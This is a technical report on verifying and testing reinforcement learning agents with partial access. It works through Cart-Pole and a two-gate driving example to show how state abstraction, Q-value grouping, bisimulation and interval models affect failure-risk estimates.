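# Grey-box verification and testing of reinforcement learning agents by state abstraction

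## What is being checked, and how much of the agent can the assessor see?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Developers want such agents to control cars and energy systems, where a rare mistake can hurt people, so someone has to find out before deployment how often a trained agent fails and under what conditions. But even a toy agent can meet more situations than anyone could check one by one. State abstraction techniques group those situations into a manageable number of classes, so that a test generator or a proof tool can work on the classes. In grey-box assessment, the assessor can usually see more than the agent's actions but not every number inside it.

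### The agent and its task

The usual teaching example is Cart-Pole, a simulated balancing task. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the official description in the Gymnasium library of training tasks, specifies a cart on a frictionless track with a pole attached by a free hinge. The cart, pole and track make up the environment. At every step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and chooses one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The simulator then computes the next four numbers and gives a reward of 1. A run, called an episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version). Episodes differ because the simulator draws each of the four starting numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05. Farama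 Foundation's *Basic Usage* notes that the same loop of observation, action and reward applies to chess and robot control.

The four numbers at one moment are a concrete state. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and it is now usually a neural network. Many agents in the testing literature learn Q-values, which are the network's estimates, one for each action, of the total future reward after taking that action.

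$$Q(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action the agent takes now, $r_t$ the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In Cart-Pole with $\gamma = 0.99$, the true sum cannot exceed 100. Suppose the network outputs 61 for left and 58 for right, so the agent pushes left. An assessor who can read both numbers, rather than only see the action, also learns that the choice was fairly close. The numbers are estimates of future reward, so they can be wrong, and a high value does not mean that an action is safe.

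Researchers model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the standard Cart-Pole simulator, only the starting state is random, but if gusts of wind were added, every push would have several possible outcomes. An MDP does not specify which action the agent takes. Once the policy is fixed, the result is a process driven by chance alone, called the induced chain, and a question about the safety of a trained agent is a question about this chain.

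### What counts as a failure

Total reward does not reliably show whether an agent has failed. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the testing tool STARLA, separates two kinds of fault. An episode has a functional fault if it contains a state that breaks a requirement, such as a collision, whatever the reward. It has a reward fault if its total reward falls below a threshold. A functional fault may increase the reward, as when a car ignores a stop sign and arrives sooner. Even when the reward function penalizes unsafe actions, an episode can include one and still end with an acceptable total.

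For Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues count only one event as a functional fault: the cart moving more than 2.4 units from the centre, because that could damage the equipment. They treat a fallen pole as a normal end to the episode. So an episode in which the pole falls at step 30 earns a reward of 30 and has no functional fault, while an episode in which the cart balances the pole for 190 steps and then leaves the track earns 190 and has one. A high average reward therefore doesn't rule out functional faults. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 475 out of 500 for the task. An agent that lasts all 500 steps in 95% of episodes and leaves the track at step 100 in the other 5% averages 480, with a functional fault in one episode out of twenty. Another assessor could reasonably count the fallen pole as the failure, and every failure rate depends on that choice.

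A failure can lie in one decision or build up over an episode, and the difference is easy to compute in Cart-Pole. The OCaml package *fehu*, a third-party version of the task with Gymnasium's physical constants, uses a force of 10, a total mass of 1.1 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. Ignoring the pole's pull, one push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.18 units per second, which shifts the cart by less than 0.004 units over the next step. The track extends 2.4 units on either side, so one wrong push near the centre hardly matters.

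Suppose the cart is at 2.39, moving outward at 1 unit per second. It will travel about 0.02 units in the next step and leave the track whichever way the agent pushes, so an assessor who inspected only this final decision would find no mistake in it. Braking from that speed takes about 0.055 units, so the last chance to stay on the track came near 2.345, about two steps earlier. The drift that produced the speed may have begun much earlier.

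*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step checks. A step-wise check takes the network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs, and determines whether $f(x)$ is in $Y$ for any $x$ in $X$. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, $X$ contains every sensor reading within a noise margin of that situation, and the unsafe output is "forward". A multi-step check determines whether any episode from a given set of start states can reach an unsafe state, so it has to analyse the policy and the environment together. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound.

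Step-wise rules can also be hard to write. In Cart-Pole, to bring the cart back from the edge with the pole upright, an agent must first push outward a little to tip the pole inward. The sensible-sounding rule "never push outward near the edge" would forbid this. Even so, the tools for the step-wise question are far better than those for the multi-step question. Marzari and colleagues' table of methods has only three entries that deal with the multi-step question, and the team found no standard benchmarks for it.

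### Testing and model checking

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) defines a test case as setting the environment to an initial state $s_0$, letting the agent run, and passing the outcome to an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the agent failed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a key that fixes all the simulator's random draws, so a test case becomes a pair $(s_0, \text{key})$ and gives the same result every time for a deterministic policy. For Cart-Pole, the oracle would return 1 (fail) if the cart's position ever passes 2.4 in either direction, and 0 (pass) otherwise.

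One failing test shows that the agent can fail, at least in the simulator. Passing tests can only bound the probability of failure. If an assessor draws start states at random and sees no failure in 299 independent episodes, then with 95% confidence the failure probability is at most 1%, because an agent with a higher failure probability would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$). Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million episodes without a failure. These bounds hold only for start states drawn in the same way.

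A model checker explores all possible executions of a model of the system. It either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample, an execution that violates the requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with falsification, which searches for a single input that leads to a violation. Falsification is good at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none.

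The requirement has to be in a form that a machine can evaluate, and for behaviour over time that form is temporal logic. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": "next", "eventually" (or "finally", written F), "always" (G) and "until" (U). Probabilistic versions attach a bound to the whole. With the label "unsafe" on every state in which the cart has left the track, a typical property reads

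$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,F^{\le 100}\ \text{unsafe}\,]$$

or, in plain words: the probability that the cart leaves the track within 100 steps is at most 1%.

To check such a property on an induced chain, a tool can work backwards from the deadline. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. For unsafe states $p_k(s)$ is 1 at once. For all others $p_0(s) = 0$, and

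$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,\pi(s),s')\; p_{k-1}(s').$$

In a made-up chain with three states, a cart at "centre" stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to "edge" with probability 0.1. From "edge" it returns to the centre with probability 0.8 and falls off the track with probability 0.2. Starting at the centre, the risk of falling is zero within one step, 2% (0.1 × 0.2) within two and 3.8% within three. It reaches 84% within 100 steps, which the one-step risk does not indicate.

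Real tools do the same kind of computation on larger models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the model checker Storm on Orchard, a children's game in which players throw a die and try to collect all the fruit before a raven arrives. Storm builds the model, solves the equations and calculates that the best possible play wins with probability 0.6314. It can also fix one policy and analyse the induced chain. The policy that maximises the chance of winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, while the best policy for collecting cherries does so with probability 0.91. What a particular agent achieves can therefore fall short of what the environment permits. A trained agent follows one policy, usually not an optimal one, so the assessor needs the result for that policy.

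The tool COOL-MC connects neural-network policies to the model checker Storm. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts in the initial state, queries the policy for its action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for every new state. Storm then computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation would estimate it from sampled episodes. The guarantee covers only the model, so if the model has the physics wrong, the computed probability may be wrong for the real system.

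### State explosion

The full version of Orchard has about 22,500 states, while a reduced version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90. Such growth is typical because every additional variable multiplies the number of states, an effect called state explosion.

Cart-Pole looks simpler than Orchard and is far worse. Its four variables are real numbers, and a tool like COOL-MC expects something countable; *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for instance, represents every state as a list of whole numbers. A computer does store real numbers with finite precision, but four 32-bit numbers still allow up to $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, combinations. So suppose the assessor cuts the range of each variable into 100 intervals:

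| Variables | Cells at 100 intervals each | Time at one million cells per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Cart-Pole) | $100^4 = 10^8$ (100 million) | under 2 minutes |
| 10 (a robot arm with 5 joints, angle and speed of each) | $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ | about 3 million years |

Faster hardware does not rescue the second row, and two more joints multiply its figures by another hundred million.

Even 100 intervals do not make an especially fine grid. Across a track from −2.4 to 2.4, each interval is 0.048 units wide, and a cart at rest moves less than a tenth of that in the step after a push. Whether it crosses into the next interval depends on its position within the current one, which the grid does not record. The official specification sets no upper limit on the two velocities, so the assessor also has to pick a cut-off. Temporal properties can enlarge the model further, because the tool combines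 it with an automaton that tracks progress on the formula. Marzari and colleagues warn that this product can be exponentially larger than the original system.

Testing does not require listing every state, but it cannot cover them all. Zolfagharian and colleagues call exhaustive testing of reinforcement learning agents impossible because of the size of the state space and the resources each simulated run takes.

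The solution is to merge states, which sometimes leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Volk and colleagues shrink the Orchard model by 95% this way, presumably because the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable. Such symmetries are rare when a neural network acts in a continuous task, so the assessor has to decide which differences between states are safe to ignore. The evidence for that decision depends on what the assessor can see.

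### What an assessor may hold

In practice access comes in pieces, and an assessor may have any combination of these:

- A simulator, which runs the agent and records the states, actions and rewards of each episode.
- The power to reset the simulator to a chosen state, including states that normal episodes seldom reach. Control over the random draws belongs here too, and not every simulator grants it: Mazouni and Gotlieb report that, as far as they know, nobody can entirely control the randomness of the driving simulator CARLA.
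- The training log, meaning the episodes through which the agent learned. It is rich in failures, since a half-trained agent makes many mistakes, but some of them are mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes.
- The Q-values or action probabilities behind each decision.
- The weights of the neural network, with its architecture.
- A model of the environment, with the transition probabilities written out so that a program can compute with them. A simulator is weaker than this, because it yields one sampled outcome at a time and no list of all possible outcomes.

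Some of these items concern the agent and others the environment, and access to one does not imply access to the other. COOL-MC only needs to query the policy for actions, and no method needs less from the agent, but it also requires a complete model of the environment. A step-wise network verifier needs every weight and must solve a problem that is NP-hard in general, but it requires no model of the environment because it checks nothing beyond the network's output.

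MDPFuzz is a tool that mutates start states to provoke failures. It works without access to the internals of the agent or environment, but it must be able to set the simulator's state, so someone who can only watch a deployed robot could not run it.

A middle course between a bare simulator and a full model is to have a program explore the environment, learn the transition probabilities from what it observes, and run the model checker on the learned model. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a body of work of this kind and notes that its guarantees are approximate. The approximation comes from the learned model, since the model checker's arithmetic is as exact as before.

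### Labels that disagree

Papers compress all this into "white-box", "black-box" and a few words in between, and they do not agree on what the words mean.

In 2022, Zolfagharian and colleagues defined white-box testing as testing with access to the internals and the training data, black-box testing as testing with access to neither, and "data-box" testing as testing with access to the training data only. They classified STARLA as data-box. But STARLA uses two quantities that are not training data. It groups states by the Q-values of all available actions, and one of its search criteria uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to actions.

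A year later, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presented a monitor that predicts safety violations while the agent runs. It also reads Q-values, but the paper calls it "black-box". The definitions had changed, so that grey-box now meant access to inputs, outputs and the training data, and black-box meant observed input-output behaviour "including the agent's Q-values". The STARLA paper justifies its approach on the ground that testers often have the training data, whereas the SMARLA paper argues that they usually do not. Zolfagharian's thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), joins the two methods and keeps the black-box label for SMARLA.

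That choice has some merit, because a Q-learning agent's Q-values are the network's output layer, so a program can read them without touching the hidden layers. But the finished product need not expose them. A Cart-Pole controller outputs "left" or "right", and a vendor who sells it as a sealed unit has no reason to output anything more. Agents trained by other methods may have no Q-values.

Other authors define "black-box" more narrowly. Mazouni and Gotlieb reserve the term for cases in which the tester observes only the interaction between agent and environment. In *CORE-RL* (2026), the evaluator is in the position of a customer who submits a state and gets back an action, with no access to parameters, gradients or training configuration and no knowledge of the environment in which the vendor trained the agent. SMARLA is not black-box by either definition. The label also doesn't always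 apply to a whole tool, since *Gimitest* (2026) presents a single testing tool that accesses the policy's internals for white-box attacks and alters its observations for black-box ones.

| Method | What it uses of the agent | What it needs of the environment | Authors' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | actions, seen through the episodes they produce | simulator, start state of the tester's choice | black-box |
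| CORE-RL | the action for any submitted state | an environment of the evaluator's own | black-box |
| SMARLA | Q-values | ordinary episodes | black-box |
| STARLA | Q-values, action probabilities, training log | simulator, reset to chosen states | data-box |
| COOL-MC | the action for any submitted state | complete model | – |
| Step-wise network verifier | all weights | nothing | – |

This report uses "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" to describe access to the agent only, and states what each method needs from the environment separately. A black-box method uses only the agent's actions, which the assessor gets by watching episodes or submitting states. A grey-box method uses Q-values, action probabilities or the training log, but not the network's weights. A white-box method uses the weights. By these definitions, STARLA and SMARLA are grey-box, and COOL-MC is black-box but needs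 a complete model of the environment. An assessor who has the weights of a Q-learning agent can compute its Q-values and so run the grey-box methods that rely on them, but an assessor who has only the Q-values cannot run a white-box verifier.

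## Which states can be treated as the same?

Cutting each of Cart-Pole's four variables into 100 intervals sorts the concrete states into 100 million boxes. A rule that does this is an abstraction function, written $\phi$, and the boxes are its abstract states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines $\phi$ as any function from the concrete states to a set of abstract ones. Rounding a position up to the next whole number qualifies, and so does putting every state into a single box. Abel illustrates a sensible choice with a wide, empty hallway that has an exit at the far end. Only the distance to the exit matters for choosing a route, so $\phi$ can ignore the sideways coordinate and reduce a grid of $N \times M$ squares to $M$ abstract states.

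A model checker also needs transition probabilities between the groups. The members of a group may behave differently, so Abel gives each concrete state $s$ a weight $w(s)$, makes the weights in every group add up to 1, and averages:

$$P_\phi(C,a,C') = \sum_{s\in C} w(s) \sum_{s'\in C'} P(s,a,s')$$

Here $C$ and $C'$ are abstract states, and the inner sum is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to any member of $C'$. If this sum is the same for every member of $C$, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, they should match how often the agent is in each member, which can change from one step to the next. When it does, fixed weights give wrong probabilities at some steps. The abstract states then lack the Markov property, because the next one depends on more than the current one.

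### Same action, same Q-values, same behaviour

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings earlier researchers' rules for merging states into one framework. It ranks five rules from fine to coarse, and three of them matter most for testing and verification.

The coarsest rule merges two states if the best policy takes the same action in both. Cart-Pole has two actions, so this rule leaves at most two abstract states, "push left" and "push right". Someone who already knows the best policy can still write it down as one action per group. But Li and colleagues proved that solving the averaged model may give a worse policy, because the averages mix states with very different prospects.

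A finer rule merges two states only if their optimal Q-values, written $Q^*$, agree for every action. Solving the merged model then produces an optimal policy for the real environment.

The finest of the five is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each abstract state:

$$\sum_{s'\in C} P(s_1,a,s') = \sum_{s'\in C} P(s_2,a,s') \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and abstract state } C$$

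The definition is circular, since it uses the groups it defines. In practice, a program starts with a few large groups, splits any group whose states don't satisfy the definition together, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Bisimulation preserves the value of every policy that acts the same way in all states of a group. Any grouping that satisfies bisimulation also satisfies the Q-value rule, but the reverse is not always true.

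Bisimulation needs two adjustments for a safety check. First, the program has to start by separating unsafe states from safe ones, because the reward may not indicate a crash. Second, the assessor should compare states in the induced chain, using the action this particular policy takes in each, because the trained agent may act differently in two states that are equivalent in the environment. In Abel's hallway, for example, the squares of one row are equivalent for reaching the exit, but an agent that seldom trained along the left wall might turn around there.

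With both adjustments, merged states have exactly the same probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps. For $k = 0$ this holds because no group mixes safe and unsafe states. If it holds for $k-1$ steps, every group $C$ has a single risk $p_{k-1}(C)$, and for a safe state $s$

$$p_k(s) = \sum_{C} \Big[\sum_{s'\in C} P(s,\pi(s),s')\Big]\, p_{k-1}(C).$$

The bracketed expression is the same for every state in a group, so $p_k$ is too. A model checker can therefore work on the groups and get the same answer as on the full chain.

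### Equal value, unequal danger

Unlike bisimulation, merging states by Q-values does not require a model of the environment. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose Q-values for STARLA in 2022, reasoning that the agent cannot distinguish two states with identical Q-values. They also preferred Q-values to the same-action rule, which matches states by their highest-valued action and ignores the values of the others.

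That is a good reason if the aim is to cover the different situations an agent distinguishes, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure how often the agent crashes. For example, suppose two states have one available action each. The agent collects a total reward of exactly 5 from the first state. From the second, it has an even chance of collecting 10 or of crashing and collecting nothing. Both Q-values are 5, so the rule merges the states. With equal weights, the merged model assigns both a crash risk of 25%, although the true risk is zero for the first and 50% for the second.

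A larger penalty for crashing reduces the problem without removing it. If a crash gives a reward of −90, a state with a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of a crash is again worth 5 (9.5 minus 4.5) and merges with the safe one. States with equal values would be equally dangerous if the only reward were −1 for a crash, without discounting, because the Q-value would then be minus the crash probability. But nobody trains a delivery robot on that reward alone, since the robot could earn the maximum by never moving.

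A second problem is that the theory defines the rule using $Q^*$, the true values under the best policy, while a tester uses the network's estimates. If a driving agent has rarely encountered ice, its network may output the same Q-values for a dry bend and an icy one, and the rule will then merge them. The grouping repeats the agent's mistake of missing the difference. I think this is the more serious of the two objections, because it affects the states that a tester most needs to keep apart.

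### Nearly equal states

States are rarely exactly equal, and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) starts from the observation that exact rules are useless where no two situations are quite alike. In an experiment in Abel's thesis, exact merging by Q-values merged none of the 100 states in a randomly generated MDP. The approximate rule merges two states if their Q-values differ by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for every action.

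A tolerance does not determine the groups uniquely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a state worth 0.9 can be grouped with a state worth 0 or with one worth 1.8, but not with both, because those two are too far apart. Finding the smallest valid set of groups is NP-hard in general. A common workaround is to divide the scale of Q-values into buckets of fixed width and merge states that share a bucket for every action, as STARLA does. Two nearly equal values can still fall into different buckets.

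How much does the tolerance cost? Abel proves that

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from $s$ under the best policy, $V^{\pi_\phi}(s)$ is the same quantity under the policy that solves the merged model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The proof has three steps. Merging shifts the Q-values by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because an error of up to $\varepsilon$ can enter at every step and the discounted errors add up to that sum. The merged model may then overrate one action and underrate the best one, so its choice can be worse by twice the shift. Finally, the policy can make such a choice at every step, which brings in the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

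With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the loss is 200. No policy can earn more than 100, so this bound is too large to exclude any possible loss. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.005 for the bound to be informative, and must fall to 0.00005 to limit the loss to 1.

The bound covers the worst case, and Abel's experimental results were better. In Taxi, a standard task with a goal to reach, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the reward. Above 0.025, further merging made the reward drop suddenly. Abel's explanation is that the agent earns nothing once the groups blur the information it needs to reach the goal.

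Approximate bisimulation has a similar bound, which later researchers tightened after finding a mistake in the original proof. The bound also grows with the number of abstract states. With a thousand abstract states, rewards that match exactly, and transition probabilities that match to within 0.0001, it is about 1,980 on the same scale of 0 to 100.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, weighted the merging errors by how often a policy visits each state. Their bound removes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the linear growth with the number of states. It also allows much coarser groups. For example, an endless corridor with a reward at one end reduces to two abstract states. However, the grouping depends on the policy, and if the policy always walks away from the reward, the corridor reduces to one state.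 This dependence may suit an assessor, who has a particular policy to check. The weighting suits an assessor less well, because a well-trained agent seldom visits the states in which it crashes, so errors there barely count.

All these bounds help a designer judge how much reward an agent gives up by planning with groups. But the assessor's agent already has a policy and does not plan with the groups, so a bound on $V^{\pi_\phi}$ concerns a policy that nobody intends to deploy. The bound also limits lost reward, which can be small even when the crash risk is large.

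The merged model gives a bound on risk if its groups approximate bisimulation in the induced chain. Suppose that any two states in the same group have probabilities of moving into any given collection of groups that differ by at most $\delta$. Each step can then add at most $\delta$ to the error, so the merged model's crash probability within $k$ steps is off by at most $k\delta$. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point over 100 steps, $\delta$ must be 0.0001 or less.

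### Two gates and an icy road

A small example shows how merging states affects a safety verdict. A car with a fixed policy has to pass two gates. The road is dry in 90% of episodes and icy in the other 10%, and its condition doesn't change during an episode. At each gate the car crashes with probability 1% on a dry road and 50% on an icy one, and a crash ends the episode.

On a dry road the risk over both gates is $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%. On an icy road it is $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. The true risk is therefore $0.9 \times 1.99\% + 0.1 \times 75\%$, which is 9.3%.

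Suppose the abstraction function keeps the gate number and drops the road surface. The average crash risk at the first gate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$. An assessor who reuses this figure at the second gate gets a crash risk over both gates of $1 - 0.941^2$, or 11.5%.

That is too high because half the cars on icy roads never reach the second gate. Cars on icy roads make up only 5.3% of those that do, so the average risk there is 3.6%. The error grows with the length of the course. Over ten gates, the true risk is 18.6%, but reusing the first gate's average gives 45.6%.

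Whether merging overestimates or underestimates risk depends on the property. Suppose the 1% and 50% are chances of a skid, and the car crashes only if it skids at both gates. The true risk is then 2.5%, nearly all of it from icy roads. Using the average of 5.9% at both gates gives 5.9% of 5.9%, or 0.35%, which is about seven times too low.

In the original version, the assessor could record only that the risk at a gate is between 1% and 50%, instead of averaging. Interval models work this way. The resulting range, 2.0% to 75%, contains the true risk but is too wide to be of much use.

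An assessor who doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them from logged episodes. If none of those episodes was icy, the assessor can at best estimate the dry-road risk, which is 2.0%. The probability that twenty random episodes include no icy one is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The table compares the verdicts for two limits on the crash risk.

| Method | Computed risk | Limit 10% | Limit 5% |
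|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface kept | 9.3% | pass | fail |
| Surfaces merged, first gate's average reused | 11.5% | fail (wrong) | fail |
| Surfaces merged, only the range kept | 2.0% to 75% | undecided | undecided |
| Logs without an icy episode | 2.0% | pass | pass (wrong) |

The two wrong verdicts have different consequences. If the limit is 10%, testers who rely on the reused average reject a car that meets the requirement and waste time looking for a fault. If the limit is 5%, testers who rely on the dry logs approve a car that crashes almost twice as often as allowed.

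Splitting each gate by road surface fixes the merged model by giving it four abstract states instead of two. At the second gate, the risk is 1% on a dry road and 50% on an icy one. At the first, the risks are $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.99\%$ and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$, and the 90/10 mix of dry and icy roads again gives 9.3%. The split cannot supply missing data, but an assessor with logs only from dry roads would see that the two icy states have no data.

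Merging rules differ in whether they separate the dry and icy states. If the policy drives straight on in all weather, and that is also the best it can do, the same-action rule merges them. With a reward of 1 per gate passed and no discounting, the true values at the first gate are 1.97 on a dry road and 0.75 on an icy one, so accurate Q-values separate the states, but inaccurate ones may not. Bisimulation always separates them because the chance of failing at a gate is 1% on a dry road and 50% on an icy one. To use it, the assessor must know or be able to estimate those probabilities.

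### Groups from the environment's code

The simulator's source code can also show which distinctions matter. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) and *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2025) use symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code. If the simulator of the two gates contains a line such as "if the road is icy, use 50%, otherwise 1%", symbolic execution finds the conditions "icy" and "not icy". Ghaffari's method, SymPar, does this for every action and then intersects the results, so two states share a group only if they follow the same path whichever action the agent takes. SymPar needs the environment's code but no information from the agent.

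Even a large number of states can fall into a few groups. SymPar produced 33 groups for a simple maze at both 10 by 10 and 1,000 by 1,000. Groups can also have curved borders, which a rectangular grid can only approximate. In a braking task, agents that learned on 81 such groups failed in 10.9% of cases, compared with 18.0% for agents that learned on 81 rectangular tiles.

These results concern learning. Ghaffari did not use the groups to prove anything about safety, but he did check whether states in the same group lead to similar total rewards. He checked five groups of five states in each of three tasks, and the rewards within a group varied by at most 0.3%. States with similar rewards can still differ in crash risk, as the example of the two states worth 5 shows.

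The computation needed for the analysis can grow exponentially with the number of branches in the code. For programs without loops, Ghaffari proves that every state falls into exactly one group. With loops there may be infinitely many paths, so the tool stops early and puts all the unexplored cases into one extra group.

Following the same path is also a weaker condition than bisimulation, because two states can pass through the same formula with very different numbers. A straightforward Cart-Pole simulator applies one set of equations everywhere and branches mainly to test whether the episode has ended. Grouping its states by path would separate those one push from the end and leave almost all the others in a single group. Likewise, if the car's simulator computes the crash risk from a friction coefficient, without an "if", dry and icy roads follow the same path and SymPar has no basis for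 separating them.

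## How can a proof on abstract states hold for the real agent?

A merged model that averages over its groups can overestimate or underestimate the risk, so passing a check on it proves little about the agent. Instead of averaging, a sound abstraction includes a transition from group $C$ to group $C'$ if the policy can lead from at least one state in $C$ to at least one state in $C'$. A group is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes such a model as an over-approximation because it preserves every real behaviour and may add others.

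Suppose a real episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the last one is unsafe. Each state belongs to a group, and the abstract model has a transition from each state's group to the next state's group, so the model contains a path to an unsafe group. If a search of the abstract model finds no such path, no real episode can reach an unsafe state.

A path to failure in the abstract model may not be possible for the real agent. Suppose a Cart-Pole agent always slows the cart as it moves away from the centre, so the cart approaches the edge slowly and turns back. A cart moving fast near the edge would leave the track, but no episode reaches that state. If a single group, "near the edge", holds both the slow and the fast states, the abstract model has a transition from "centre" to "near the edge" because of the slow states, and another from "near the edge" to "off the track"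 because of the fast ones. Together these transitions form a spurious counterexample, a path to failure that no episode follows. Splitting "near the edge" by speed, which is called refinement, removes this path.

For probabilities, a sound model must give an upper limit on the agent's risk. If that limit meets the requirement, the agent does too, but if it is too high, the assessor can't yet tell whether the agent meets the requirement. The range of 2.0% to 75% for the car with two gates was sound but too wide to use. Most of the work on these methods goes into making the limits tight enough to be useful.

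### Regions with probability intervals

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) verify agents that sample their actions from probabilities that a neural network computes from the state. The environment in their model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. They compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within $k$ steps that holds for every start state in a given region.

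Their tool starts from the region of start states and works forward one step at a time. In each region it first needs limits on the probability of each action. The network's last layer produces a score $z_a$ for every action $a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(s)(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

An optimisation solver finds the highest and lowest score that each action receives anywhere in the region. Each neuron in the network either outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged, so the solver can treat it as a choice between two options and everything else as linear equations that contain the network's weights. With two actions, this takes four optimisations per region.

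Suppose the score for "left" lies between 1 and 2 in some region and the score for "right" between 0 and 1.5. "Left" is most likely if its own score is at its highest and the other at its lowest, which gives $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or 88%. In the opposite case it is $e^1/(e^1+e^{1.5})$, or 38%. The two extremes may never occur in the same state, so the interval from 38% to 88% can be wider than necessary, but it cannot be too narrow. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 minus the other action's lowest score where that score itself belongs. It would give 73% here, which is not a valid upper limit, so this is presumably a misprint.)

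Next, the tool uses the environment's equations to calculate where each action leads from the region, and encloses all the possible successors in a new region. The result is an interval MDP, a model whose transitions carry ranges of probabilities instead of single values. A model checker then works backwards from the deadline, as it would on an ordinary induced chain, but always assumes the worst values that the ranges allow. In slightly simplified form, the bound for a region $C$ is 1 if $C$ contains any failure state, and otherwise

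$$\hat p_k(C) = \max_{j}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_a q(a)\,\hat p_{k-1}(C_{j,a}), \qquad \hat p_0(C) = 0.$$

Here $j$ ranges over the parts into which the tool has split $C$, $q$ ranges over all action probabilities within the limits for part $j$, and $C_{j,a}$ is the region containing the successors of part $j$ under action $a$.

In the example, suppose "left" leads to a region with a bound of 2% and "right" to one with a bound of 10%. The worst case gives "right" as much probability as possible, 62%, so the bound is $0.62 \times 10\% + 0.38 \times 2\%$, or 7.0%. If the agent's actual state makes it choose "left" with probability 80%, the same sum is 3.6%. The bound is higher because it has to hold wherever in the region the agent is.

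The bound is never lower than the true risk. Any concrete state $s$ lies in one of the parts $j$, and the policy's true probabilities in $s$ are among the permitted values of $q$. Each true successor lies in the region $C_{j,a}$, so if the bound is valid for $k-1$ steps, it holds for that successor. The maximum over all $j$ and $q$ is therefore at least the true risk of $s$ over $k$ steps. The argument gives no lower bound on that risk. Bacci and Parker also compute a variant that assumes the most favourable probabilities in each range, but this isn't a lower bound either, because it still uses the worst part of each region, and the agent may never be in that part.

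### Splitting regions, and the shape of a region

To tighten the bound, Bacci and Parker split a region whenever the probability of some action varies across it by more than a chosen threshold. They first evaluate the network at 1,000 random points in the region. If an action's probability varies by more than the threshold among these points, the tool splits the region immediately. If not, the solver computes the true range of the probability, because random points can miss the extremes.

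The same concern arises in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which deals with an aircraft controller that issues climb and descend instructions. A plot of the network's choices had areas that appeared to contain a single instruction, but a plot shows only finitely many points. To guarantee that no other instruction occurred between those points, a network verifier had to determine which instructions were possible in each cell.

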